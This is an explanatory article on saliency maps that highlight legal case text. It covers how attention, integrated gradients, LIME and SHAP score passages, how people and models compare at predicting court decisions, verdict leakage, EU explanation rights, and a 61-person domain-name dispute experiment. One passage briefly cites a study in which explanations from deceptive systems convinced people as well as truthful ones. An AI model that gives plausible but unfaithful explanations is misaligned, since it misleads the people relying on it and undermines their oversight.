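# Saliency maps and human prediction of court decisions

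## What a saliency map of a legal case is and why people are shown one

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it counted in a computer model's prediction. The map usually appears as a coloured overlay on a photograph. On a text, it appears as highlighting that is strongest on the words or sentences that counted most. Researchers in law and computing have highlighted judgments, complaints and statements of fact in this way, often to show why a model predicts that one side will win.

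Legal outcome prediction means predicting, from a case's text or data, how a court or tribunal decides it. Interest in it goes back at least to the 1960s, and machine learning has made it a busy field. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023. Of these, 78 used Chinese cases, and at least 27 dealt with the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Developers usually train a model on the texts and outcomes of past cases, adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs match those outcomes as often as possible. They then test it on cases they held back. Many papers report accuracy above 90%.

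A lawyer, judge or layperson may see a model's prediction with some of the case text highlighted. Measuring the model's accuracy does not establish whether this helps them judge the case better.

### Three tasks under one name

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) distinguishes three tasks that this literature calls "prediction". Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a published judgment. A keyword search can often do this without machine learning, as *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) notes in summarising the scheme. Outcome categorisation means sorting decided cases by how they ended, typically using the part of the judgment that sets out the facts, after researchers have removed any mention of the result. Outcome forecasting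 means predicting a decision the court has not yet made, using documents that already exist, such as a complaint or a lower court's ruling.

A lawyer would use the word "prediction" only for forecasting. Medvedeva and McBride found data suitable for forecasting in just 12 of their 171 papers, and only 7 of those 12 worked from text. Most of the others used facts taken from final judgments. This is a problem because the judge who writes the facts section already knows how the case will be decided. By then the court has settled the points the parties disputed and left out whatever didn't matter under the legal rule it applied. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing can't use this text because it hasn't been written yet.

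The difference shows up in the scores. In one set of experiments on the European Court of Human Rights, which Medvedeva and McBride report, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.92 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts that the court had published soon after receiving the complaint. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things: how many of the cases a model labels as violations really are violations, and how many of the real violations it catches.)

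It is unclear how much of that drop comes from hints of the verdict in the later text. Mumford and colleagues, who treat categorisation as a practical stand-in for forecasting, caution that nobody has proved such hints exist. The early summaries also rest on the applicant's side of the story and may contain less information, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to leaked verdicts. Either way, a person who sees highlighting needs to know which task the model performed. If the model learned from judges' own write-ups, the most strongly highlighted phrase may be one a judge chose because it supported the result.

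### How software turns a prediction into scores

*Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, surveys 40 papers that apply explanation methods to legal text. ("NLLP" stands for natural legal language processing.) Most of these papers explain single predictions, and very few try to describe a model's behaviour as a whole. Three families of methods produce most of the highlighting.

The first family uses attention weights, which some neural networks compute anyway in the course of making a prediction. The network represents each word or sentence i as a list of numbers, hᵢ, and calculates a raw relevance score for it, eᵢ. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

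αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The next layer of the network receives the weighted sum α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ. For instance, three sentences with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a display would colour the first sentence most strongly. Displaying the weights takes little extra computation because the network has already calculated them. But the weights are never negative, so they do not show whether a sentence made a win more or less likely. They also measure only how much of a sentence passes into the next layer, and later layers may make little use of it. Modern language models contain many sets of attention weights at many depths, so somebody has to decide which to display or how to average them.

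Integrated gradients, the best-known method of the second family, starts from the output. A gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when one input number changes slightly. Taken only at the actual text, it can mislead: once a model is nearly certain, small changes barely move the prediction, and even a decisive phrase may have a gradient close to zero. The method therefore begins with an empty stand-in for the text, called the baseline, moves in small steps from there to the real text, and adds up the gradients along the way:

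IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here F is the model's prediction, x the real input, x′ the baseline, and t the fraction of the path covered so far. A model represents each word by hundreds of numbers, so the software sums the results for each word's numbers. In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) describe a row of padding tokens, the filler that pads short texts to a standard length, as a possible baseline. They added up the scores by paragraph because the legal annotations used for comparison marked whole paragraphs.

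Integrated gradients produces scores that sum to the difference between the prediction for the real text and the prediction for the baseline. If a complaint gets 0.90 and the baseline gets 0.50, the word scores add up to 0.40, though some may be negative. A different baseline would give different scores, and no text is obviously the neutral version of a lawsuit.

The third family is the easiest to grasp. Take a word out, run the model again, and see how far the prediction moves:

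sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

In an invented domain name dispute, for example, a trademark owner complains that someone else has registered an internet address containing the mark, and asks a panel to order its transfer. The complaint includes the statement that the respondent (the person who registered the address) "offered to sell" it to the trademark owner. A model predicts a 0.90 chance of transfer. Without the words "offered to sell", the chance falls to 0.60, so the phrase scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Without "respondent", it falls only to 0.88, so that word scores 0.02. The ranking makes legal sense because panels can treat an offer to sell the address to the mark's owner at a profit as a sign of bad faith, while every complaint has a respondent.

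To colour the page, a program can divide each score by the largest one in the document. "Offered to sell" gets 0.30/0.30 = 1.00 and appears in solid orange. "Respondent" gets 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07, and appears in a tint so faint that most readers would miss it. Words whose removal raises the chance of transfer have negative scores and can appear in a second colour, such as blue.

Dividing every score by the largest one hides how large the scores were, so the top phrase would be just as bright in a dispute where no phrase moved the prediction by more than 0.03 as in one where a phrase moved it a lot. Designers can also hide everything below a cut-off, or colour whole sentences even when the scores are for individual words. Most of the methods in the survey by Resck and colleagues work on words, but a few papers score or colour sentences, which are easier to take in on a long page.

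Removing one item at a time can miss an important fact if the text states it twice. Suppose the complaint in the example makes the same point with both "offered to sell" and "asked for $5,000". The model predicts 0.90 if either phrase is present and 0.60 if both are gone. Deleting either phrase alone leaves the prediction at 0.90, so both phrases score zero and the most important fact in the case stays white on the map.

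Two popular relatives of the removal method deal with this by deleting words in combination. LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of the text with random words missing, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the copy and 0 if it is missing. The fitting procedure sets the weights to bring g as close as possible to the model's real predictions, and copies that are more like the original have more influence on the fit. The weight wᵢ is word i's score.

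SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the members of a team. A word's score is its average contribution over every possible set S of the other words:

φᵢ = Σ k!(n − k − 1)!/n! × (f(S with i) − f(S))

The sum runs over all such sets, k is the number of words in S, and n is the number of words in the text. In the changed example, considering only the two phrases, "offered to sell" adds 0.30 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Its score is the average, 0.15, and "asked for $5,000" gets the same score, so both phrases are now highlighted. The number of sets doubles with every additional word, which makes the full calculation slow, so practical versions of SHAP work from a sample or take shortcuts.

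The simpler methods are also hard to apply to long legal documents. For one of their comparisons, Staliūnaitė and colleagues blanked out entire paragraphs of European Court of Human Rights cases, because blanking out each token (a word or piece of a word) would have taken too much computation. Every deletion method also tests the model on broken sentences that no litigant would write, so the model's output can change because of the broken wording as well as the missing fact.

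### How highlighting might help

The people who build these displays have said little about what the displays are for. Resck and colleagues complain that the papers in their survey generally do not discuss the role and value of explanations. Medvedeva and McBride found that most prediction papers promise to help "legal professionals" without saying whether they mean judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers or clerks. Highlighting could plausibly improve a person's judgment in three ways, which call for different tests.

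One reason to show people a saliency map is to save them reading time. A case file may be dozens of pages long while the outcome depends on two sentences, and a reader who finds those sentences sooner has more time to think about them. An experimenter would look for shorter reading times at equal accuracy, or for higher accuracy under a deadline. But readers may skip the text that isn't highlighted, which hurts their predictions when the model has missed something relevant.

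Highlighting might also help people tell good advice from bad. If the model predicts a transfer and the brightest word on the page is "respondent", a sensible reader would conclude that the model relied on an irrelevant word and would give the prediction less weight. If "offered to sell" is brightest, the reader has some reason to accept the prediction. Testing this requires measuring accuracy separately on cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. An average over all cases can hide a failure, since highlighting that simply makes people follow the model more often raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second. Following AI advice when it is wrong is called overreliance.

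The last idea is that people may learn from the highlighting. Someone who has seen fifty highlighted disputes may pick up what panels respond to and then predict the fifty-first better without help. To find out, a researcher has to remove the highlighting and test people again. The distinction between categorisation and forecasting matters here because people who use a model trained on the facts sections of judgments can learn how judges write up a decision, which is of limited use for predicting the outcome of a new complaint.

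### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drove the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If the model in the domain name dispute had based its prediction on the length of the complaint, because long complaints happened to succeed more often in its training data, highlighting "offered to sell" would be plausible but unfaithful. If the model had instead relied on the word "respondent", highlighting that word would be faithful but implausible.

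An absurd-looking map is useful to a reader who wants to catch a bad prediction. A map that always highlights legally sensible passages, whatever the model is doing, gives no warning and may add to unearned trust. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people found the explanations of deceptive systems as convincing as those of truthful ones. A map can save reading time without being very faithful to the model, because highlighting the legally important sentences helps a reader in a hurry even if the model reached its prediction by another route.

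Many studies compare a model's highlighting with rationales, which are the passages that a lawyer has marked, or a court has cited, as the reason for the outcome. A good match shows that the highlighting is plausible to lawyers, but not whether it is faithful to the model. A poor match may mean that the map misrepresents the model, as saliency methods can, or that it accurately shows that the model relied on poor reasons. Telling these possibilities apart requires tests on the model itself.

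### What an experiment has to compare

To test whether highlighting helps people, a researcher has to separate its effect from that of the prediction usually shown with it. A full experiment has three conditions, and a fourth is worth adding.

| Condition | What participants get along with the case |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing |
| Prediction-only | The model's predicted outcome |
| Explained | The predicted outcome and the highlighting |
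| Highlighting-only | The highlighting, with no predicted outcome |

The second row matters because it separates the effect of the highlighting from that of the prediction. Suppose, for example, that people are right in 60% of cases unaided, 72% with the prediction, and 73% with the prediction and highlighting. An experimenter who ran only the first and third conditions would report a 13-point gain from "explainable AI", even though the prediction alone accounts for 12 points. Any claim about highlighting in an advice tool should therefore be based on the difference between the explained and prediction-only conditions.

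The highlighting-only condition tests the map as a reading aid. It also fits situations in which a court would welcome help with a long file but would not want a machine to suggest the answer. The condition does not fully separate the highlighting from the model's prediction. If the program colours only the passages that favour a transfer, participants can guess what the model predicted.

The comparison should also include the model's accuracy by itself. If the model in the invented example is right 80% of the time, people who reach 73% with its help have improved on their own performance but would have done better to copy every prediction. Complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, is much harder to achieve than an improvement on people's unaided accuracy. All of these comparisons matter when interpreting the one direct experiment on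 highlighting and legal prediction found so far, in which 61 people judged domain name disputes.

### Why law asks for explanations at all

Lawyers care about explanations mainly for the sake of fairness, rather than accuracy. The right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges courts to give reasons for their judgments and to disclose the relevant material they hold, so that the parties can answer it. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, apply this to courts that use AI, where a litigant who cannot learn how a system arrived at its output cannot contest it. Contesting an output may improve accuracy by correcting an error, but some of the theories of justice they discuss also value it as a way of respecting the person whose case it is, even where the result stays the same. An explanation could therefore fail every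 test of speed and accuracy and still be owed to the losing party. A plausible but unfaithful map would serve that purpose poorly, since the litigant would be arguing against reasons that played no part in the system's output.

European Union law now includes two relevant rights to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that this right covers only fully automated decisions, so it does not apply when a judge consults a prediction. The AI Act goes further and, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, entitles people to explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain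 high-risk systems and seriously affects the person. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page classes systems that assist judicial authorities, or that are used in alternative dispute resolution, as high-risk. The Act also requires, in the provision on the Commission's *Article 14* page, that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

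Not all of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the oversight rules for such systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk to 2 December 2027. It did not change Article 86, the right to an explanation, which falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. It is unsettled how much a litigant can do with that right before the classification rules apply.

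## Benchmarks: how well people and models predict court decisions separately

How much highlighting can improve a prediction depends on how well people and models predict on their own. Several groups have measured this, and in nearly all of their work an accurate prediction is one that matches the court's decision.

### People without help

Mumford and colleagues recruited 41 final-year students to judge complaints under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Eleven studied computer science and had no legal training. Twenty were law students who had taken no course on the Convention, and ten were law students who had taken one or worked on research into Article 6 cases. During eight paid hours, they read the facts sections of judgments and said whether the court had found a violation, answering once after reading what had happened and again after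 reading the relevant law.

The students were right 51% of the time. The computer scientists scored 49%, the law students without a Convention course 53%, and those with Convention experience 48%, differences small enough to be due to chance. Reading the relevant law made no clear difference either. About half the students also had a structured guide to how the court reasons about Article 6, and they got through more cases but were no more accurate. The students improved slightly after seeing eight cases with their verdicts, but by then they also had two days of practice. Mumford and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the facts are not enough to work out the verdict. Lawyers who regularly argue before the court might still do better.

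Experts did much better on employment disputes. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) gave two doctoral students in employment law 1,371 cases from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. For each case, the students read a summary of the facts, averaging 88 words, and a short statement of the claims. GPT-4 had extracted both from the judgment. The students chose between four outcomes: the worker wins, loses, partly wins, or something else happens, such as a procedural order. They were right 69% of the time. The best model was T5, an older text model that the researchers had trained further on tribunal cases. It was right 62% of the time, and GPT-4 was right at most 55% of the time.

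Those model scores are now out of date, but the pattern of errors is still useful. The experts beat every model on clear wins and clear losses, with F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.80. GPT-4 did better than the experts on partial wins, scoring 0.43 to their 0.39, and it identified a few of the 11 "other" cases, where the experts identified none. Sargeant and Steffek (2024), in *Researching Legal AI*, describe these as the more complex cases. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 chose "partly wins" more readily. Its scores imply that it applied the label to about 460 cases, although only 305 were partial wins. The experts applied it to about 166 on average.

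The experts also marked the cases they felt unsure about. On those, T5 was right 54% of the time and the experts 48%. This comparison is biased against the experts because it includes only cases they found uncertain.

US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of a large group, produced the opposite ranking. Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, asked legal experts and final-year law students to predict the outcomes of 200 cases from the plaintiff's complaint alone. The experts and students scored 53%, and a model that read only the opening part of each complaint scored 63%. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so 53% is indistinguishable from tossing a coin. On the cases where the experts felt confident, they scored 60% and the model scored 67%. The experts' confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an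 average of 17.5 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the model.

Semo and colleagues counted settlements, which made up 49% of their dataset, as wins for the plaintiff. They counted unopposed dismissals, another 42%, as losses. So in about nine cases out of ten, the experts were in effect guessing whether the parties would settle, and knowing how judges apply the law may be of limited help with that.

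Semo and colleagues also describe two earlier comparisons. On Indian Supreme Court cases, five legal experts agreed with the judges 94% of the time, while the best model at the time reached 78%. The experts had read the court's discussion of the case as well as the facts, so their 94% is less impressive than it sounds. On appeals in Brazilian federal courts, every model tested beat 22 experts. Across these studies, human accuracy seems to depend at least as much on what people read about the case as on how much law they know.

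### The US Supreme Court

The best-documented comparison of human and software predictions concerns the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices mostly review lower courts' rulings and either reverse or affirm them. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) recounts its history. For the term that began in October 2002, legal scholar Theodore Ruger and colleagues asked 83 law professors and appellate lawyers to predict cases in their own fields before oral argument. The experts got 59% of cases right, or 66% when the experts on each case voted. An algorithm using six simple facts about each case, such as the type of petitioner and the ideological direction of the lower court's decision, got 75% right.

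People have done better since then, with more information. Players in FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting the court's decisions, can follow the oral argument, read the commentary and wait until just before the ruling to predict. Its founder, Josh Blackman, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players get up to 85% of cases right. For the term that began in October 2024, the league's combined predictions matched 81% of the justices' votes and 76% of case outcomes.

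Stiglitz built a model to beat that by further training Llama 3.1, a freely downloadable language model, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The model uses material from the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs and the oral argument transcript to estimate the probability that a particular justice will vote to reverse. To predict the case, a program repeatedly draws all the votes at random according to those probabilities and records which side has the majority each time.

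The model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases in the 2024 term, which Stiglitz had kept out of the training data. The score for cases can be higher than the score for votes because getting one or two votes wrong in a lopsided case doesn't change the predicted winner. The model's lead of 6 percentage points over the FantasySCOTUS players on cases is only three or four cases, since the court decided fewer than 60 that term. The players still predicted individual votes better than the model did.

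General-purpose language models have also improved quickly at predicting court decisions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three previous-generation models sided with the court in only 46% to 54% of their answers on disputes that had split the judges. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which general-purpose models, using prompts alone, correctly predicted 76% to 82% of the Supreme Court's cases for the 2023 term, slightly fewer than the human crowd.

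A high score may be weak evidence that a model understands the individual case. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. They found that much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the court's usual ideological line-up. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* reports a similar error for the previous term. An AI model given the briefs predicted that 21% of rulings would be unanimous, but 42% were.

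Highlighting from a model like this could mislead a reader even when the prediction is right. If the model predicts a justice's vote mainly from that justice's ideology, it may most strongly highlight the words that mark the case as a left-right dispute and leave the technical point that decides the case unhighlighted.

### Text that gives away the answer

After researchers delete the verdict, a judge's account of the facts may still hint at it. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from such hints, again using UK Employment Tribunal judgments. They split the judgments into individual claims, since a worker may win on unpaid wages and lose on discrimination, and tested predictions on 1,128 claims. Legal experts who reviewed these claims found language that hinted at the outcome in about a quarter of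 them.

Watson and colleagues' best model used three-word phrases and scored 0.623 on macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other outcomes. Two legal experts reading the same short summaries scored about 0.51. The researchers then used a language model to pick out phrases that plausibly revealed the result, such as "claimant failed to". It flagged 200 of the 5,000 phrases in the prediction model's vocabulary, and they ran three tests.

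A model trained only on those 200 giveaway phrases scored 0.561, still above the experts on this measure. Hiding the phrases from the original model at test time lowered its score from 0.623 to 0.609. A new model trained without them scored 0.616, almost as high as the original.

Watson and colleagues take the third result as evidence that a real legal signal remains. That may be too generous, because deleting 200 phrases doesn't restore the facts the judge chose to leave out or remove other wordings of the same hint. The list of phrases is also rough. When a law professor and a doctoral student checked a sample of 30, they agreed with each other on 73%, and the professor agreed with the software on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common wage claim, which a worker would know before the case began.

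The date of a decision can also reveal its outcome. Some older Supreme Court algorithms used information about when the court issued its decision, which isn't known at the time of the argument. Stiglitz reran one of them, published by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman in 2017, on the 2024 term. It predicted 75% of cases correctly with all its inputs. With only the inputs available at the argument, it predicted 73% correctly, the same as always guessing "reverse".

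Another problem with language models is that their training data may include material about the case being predicted. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found in early trials that models had memorised well-known human rights judgments. They therefore tested GPT-5.4 only on cases published from April 2025 onwards, although its training data ran to the end of August that year. They also gave it the court's own statement of the facts and a list of the precedents the court had cited.

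### When the commonest outcome is very common

Even with all that help, GPT-5.4 did little better than a rule of always answering "violation". The human evaluation by Raina and colleagues covered 22 cases about freedom of expression, and the court had found a violation in 17 of them, so the rule scores 77%. The model scored between 77% and 82% depending on its instructions, a difference of one case.

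The share of cases that end in a given way is that outcome's base rate, and a lopsided one flatters anybody who leans towards the usual result. The Supreme Court's is high because the justices choose most of their cases, and they tend to choose rulings they suspect are wrong. The benchmarks that report plain accuracy look rather different with the base rate alongside:

| Benchmark | Always guessing the commonest outcome | People | Best model |
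|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-trial cases, Mumford and colleagues | 60% | 51% | Not tested |
| UK Employment Tribunal, Xie and colleagues | 45% | 69% | 62% |
| US class actions, Semo and colleagues | 51% | 53% | 63% |
| US Supreme Court, 2024 term, Stiglitz | 73% | 76% | 82% |
| Freedom of expression cases, Raina and colleagues | 77% | Not tested | 82% |

The employment experts' 69% accuracy is a bigger achievement than the FantasySCOTUS players' 76%, because the experts beat the simple rule by 24 points and the players beat it by 3.

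People whose accuracy falls below the base rate may still have learned something. Mumford and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the students' answers and the verdicts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction, and the students scored 0.09. Always answering "violation" would have been more accurate but scored 0, because it doesn't distinguish between cases. Anyone testing highlighting needs a measure like this or a balanced set of cases. Otherwise, people will seem to have learned something from a display that only nudges them towards the usual outcome.

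### Predicting a judge and deciding correctly

All these scores count a prediction as correct if it matches the court's decision. That makes sense for a lawyer advising a client, because the client wants to know what the judge will do. A judge using the same tool wants to reach the right result, which can differ from what a court would decide.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, show how much the two can differ. They repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges, who each decided a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. Spamann and Klöhn had varied whether the precedent in the file supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful and active in reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. The defendant's attitude and conduct should have had no bearing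 on the legal question. Posner and Saran used the same case, with the longest documents summarised, and ran each of the four versions 25 times.

GPT-4o followed the precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges, while the precedent had no significant effect on them. The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. In that condition, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while only about 40% of the judges did. Upholding the conviction followed the law, but as a forecast it would have been wrong for about 60% of these judges.

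Posner and Saran also tried a different question, asking GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three of the four versions and 17 for the other, and the average gap between its figures and the judges' actual rates grew slightly, from 21 to 23 points. Telling the model that real judges respond to sympathy did not produce a sympathy effect either.

The experiment was limited to one case and about eight judges per version, and the judges could legally decline to follow the precedent. GPT-4o is also an old model now, although Posner and Saran got broadly similar results when they had several other models decide the case. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. This matters for highlighting because a model that had learned to predict such judges might highlight the defendant's remorse, and a lawyer comparing the highlighting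 with the judges' stated reasons would mark it as a mistake.

Raina and colleagues also found that better legal reasoning didn't bring better predictions. Three senior law students rated how fully GPT-5.4 had covered each step of the court's analysis, on a scale of 1 to 5. Instructions written by a legal expert raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45, but the model predicted one fewer of the 22 cases correctly. That difference is too small to show that the instructions hurt accuracy, but they didn't visibly improve it either. How thorough the reasoning looks may therefore be a poor guide to whether a prediction is right.

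### What happens when a person uses the model

How well a person does with the model's help depends on what they do when the AI is right and what they do when it is wrong. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of cases the person gets right when the AI is right, and s the share the person gets right when the AI is wrong. Their combined accuracy is:

a·r + (1 − a)·s

Take an AI that is right 80% of the time, and a person who gets 95% of cases right when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong:

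0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82

In 100 cases, this person correctly overrules the AI 6 times and wrongly overrules it 4 times, for a net gain of 2 correct predictions. If the person would have scored below 82% unaided, the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone, which is called complementary performance.

Now add highlighting that makes people agree with the AI more often. They get 98% right when it is right, but only 10% when it is wrong:

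0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.784 + 0.020 = 0.804

Accuracy has dropped from 82% to 80.4%, even though people now accept good advice more often. With an AI this accurate, a one-point drop in s (the rate at which people reject bad advice) lowers accuracy as much as a quarter-point rise in r (the rate at which they accept good advice) raises it. Since s fell by 20 points, r would have had to rise by 5, to 100%, to keep accuracy at 82%.

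The loss grows if the AI is less accurate than reported, as would happen if leaked text had inflated its test results. Suppose the tool is right only 65% of the time on live cases, but people trust it as much as before. Without highlighting they score 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.30, or about 72%. With it they score 0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.10, or about 67%. The extra agreement now lowers their accuracy by about 5 points, up from under 2.

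More agreement with the AI can raise or lower people's accuracy. Someone who copies every prediction has r = 1 and s = 0, so their accuracy is a. If highlighting makes people give up their disagreements at the same rate whether the AI is right or wrong, their accuracy moves towards a. People who overrule a good AI too often would improve, but they could not become more accurate than the AI this way, and people who were already more accurate than the AI would get worse.

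People and models can also be combined without explaining the model's predictions, by using those predictions only where people feel unsure. On the cases where the employment experts felt unsure, T5 was about 6 percentage points more accurate than they were. If T5 had predicted those cases and the experts the rest, overall accuracy would have risen by 6 points times the share of unsure cases, or about 2 points if they made up a third. The gain is small partly because T5 also did worse on those cases, with 54% accuracy compared with 62% overall.

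For a person and an AI to predict better together than the AI does alone, highlighting has to help the person tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones. That requires a faithful saliency map and a reader who knows enough law to notice errors. The employment experts might know enough, but Mumford and colleagues' students probably would not, since they could barely tell violations from non-violations even when given the whole facts section.

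## The direct test: 61 people judging domain name disputes with highlighted text

The one direct experiment came from a project at the MITRE Corporation, a not-for-profit company that does research for the US government. The project was aimed at government agencies, which make most legal rulings in the United States, on routine matters such as benefits, permits and immigration. Branting, Yeh and colleagues observe in *Cognitive Assistance for Administrative Adjudication* (2017) that citizens often struggle to see which facts matter to their claims, and that the officials who decide those claims face long backlogs.

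The team proposed to train a model on an agency's past decisions and then highlight the parts of a new case that most influenced the model's prediction. They hypothesised that people would decide faster and more accurately with the highlighting, even when they disagreed with the model. They saw highlighting largely as a reading aid, because a model may identify the important facts in a long file and still predict the wrong outcome.

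Privacy rules made the agencies' own files hard to get, so the team began with public documents. The most convenient were 5,587 decisions on domain name disputes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. To win one of these disputes, a trademark owner must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the mark, that the respondent has no rights or legitimate interests in the name, and that the respondent registered and is using the name in bad faith. The panel then orders or refuses a transfer.

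The model read the parts of each published decision that come before the panel's findings. The panel writes those parts too, with the result in mind, so Branting and colleagues call the task a proxy for predicting from the raw case record.

### From words to sentences to sections to a case

The team used a hierarchical attention network, which other researchers had designed to predict the ratings in Yelp and film reviews. The network summarises the words in each sentence, then the sentences in each section.

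The model first gives every word a list of numbers, learned beforehand from the domain name decisions, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A recurrent layer then processes each sentence forwards and backwards, one word at a time, keeping a running summary. This gives word i of sentence j a new list of numbers, hᵢⱼ, which also reflects the words around it. In "the respondent never offered to sell the name", for example, the new numbers for "sell" partly reflect "never".

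Next, the network gives each word an attention weight αᵢⱼ, using the softmax formula described earlier, and adds the words up into one list of numbers for the sentence:

sⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ

Another recurrent layer reads the sentences in order and produces gⱼ, a version of each sentence that takes account of its neighbours. The network gives each sentence its own attention weight βⱼ and adds the sentences up into a summary of the section:

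d = Σⱼ βⱼ gⱼ

It does this separately for the procedural history, the factual background and the parties' contentions. An ordinary layer combines the three summaries into one for the whole case, which the network uses to predict transfer or no transfer. The training data don't label which sentences matter. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match the outcomes.

Branting and colleagues illustrate the highlighting with an appeal to the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which reviews decisions about veterans' benefits. One sentence received 74% of the attention weight and appears in blue, and the next highest received 9% and appears in yellow. The blue sentence was important because it recast an issue that had seemed moot as one the board could grant, but this is a single example that the team chose.

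The highlighting can mislead readers. The sentence weights add up to 1 within each section, so in a section of two sentences, one must get at least half the weight even if the section has no bearing on the outcome. The layer that combines the sections has no attention weights, so the highlighting doesn't show how much each section counted. A bright sentence in the procedural history may have counted for much less than a paler one in the contentions. The recurrent layers also make the highlighting harder to interpret, because a sentence's weight may depend partly on information from the sentence before it.

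The team's prototype screen highlighted phrases favoring the complainant in yellow and those favoring the respondent in red, but attention weights alone can't show which side a phrase favors. One option was a simpler linear model, which gives each phrase a positive or negative weight. In motions to extend a deadline, for instance, "with the consent" had a weight of 0.285 towards granting the motion and "stipulation" a weight of 0.735 against. However, a linear model gives a phrase the same weight in every case, whatever the context.

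### A good model for common outcomes

The network predicted 94.4% of the domain name cases correctly. But complainants win about ten of these disputes for every one they lose, so always predicting that the complainant wins would be right about 91% of the time. The network's F1 score was only 0.64 for cases the complainant lost.

The team held back a tenth of the cases, or about 559, for testing. If the same skew applied there, about 51 of them were refusals. An accuracy of 94.4% and an F1 score of 0.64 then imply that the network caught about 28 of the refusals and missed about 23, nearly half of the cases a complainant would most want to be warned about. It would also have wrongly predicted a refusal in about 8 cases that ended in a transfer.

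The text did contain information that could predict the outcome. A support vector machine, an older kind of model that used counts of short phrases, predicted 90.5% of decisions correctly on a set with equal numbers of transfers and refusals, where guessing would score 50%.

On the veterans' appeals, the network was right 74.7% of the time. Some of the board's conclusions rest on facts that don't appear in the sections the network read, so no model could have predicted every case from those sections.

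For their first test on people, Branting and colleagues chose domain name disputes because the facts and issues are relatively simple and predictable. That made it easier to build an accurate model, but it also limited how much the highlighting could help, because people who can find the important facts unaided have little use for it.

### What happened when people used it

Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues tested the attention-based highlighting with 61 people and could not demonstrate any improvement in the speed or accuracy of the participants' decisions. They published the results in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* in 2021, after presenting an earlier version of the paper at a conference in 2019.

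Kevin Ashley, a specialist in AI and law, writes that both novices and experts took part. He says they had "difficulty understanding the connection between the highlighted text and the issue" they were supposed to decide. His commentary appears in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, an article by Villata, Araszkiewicz and colleagues.

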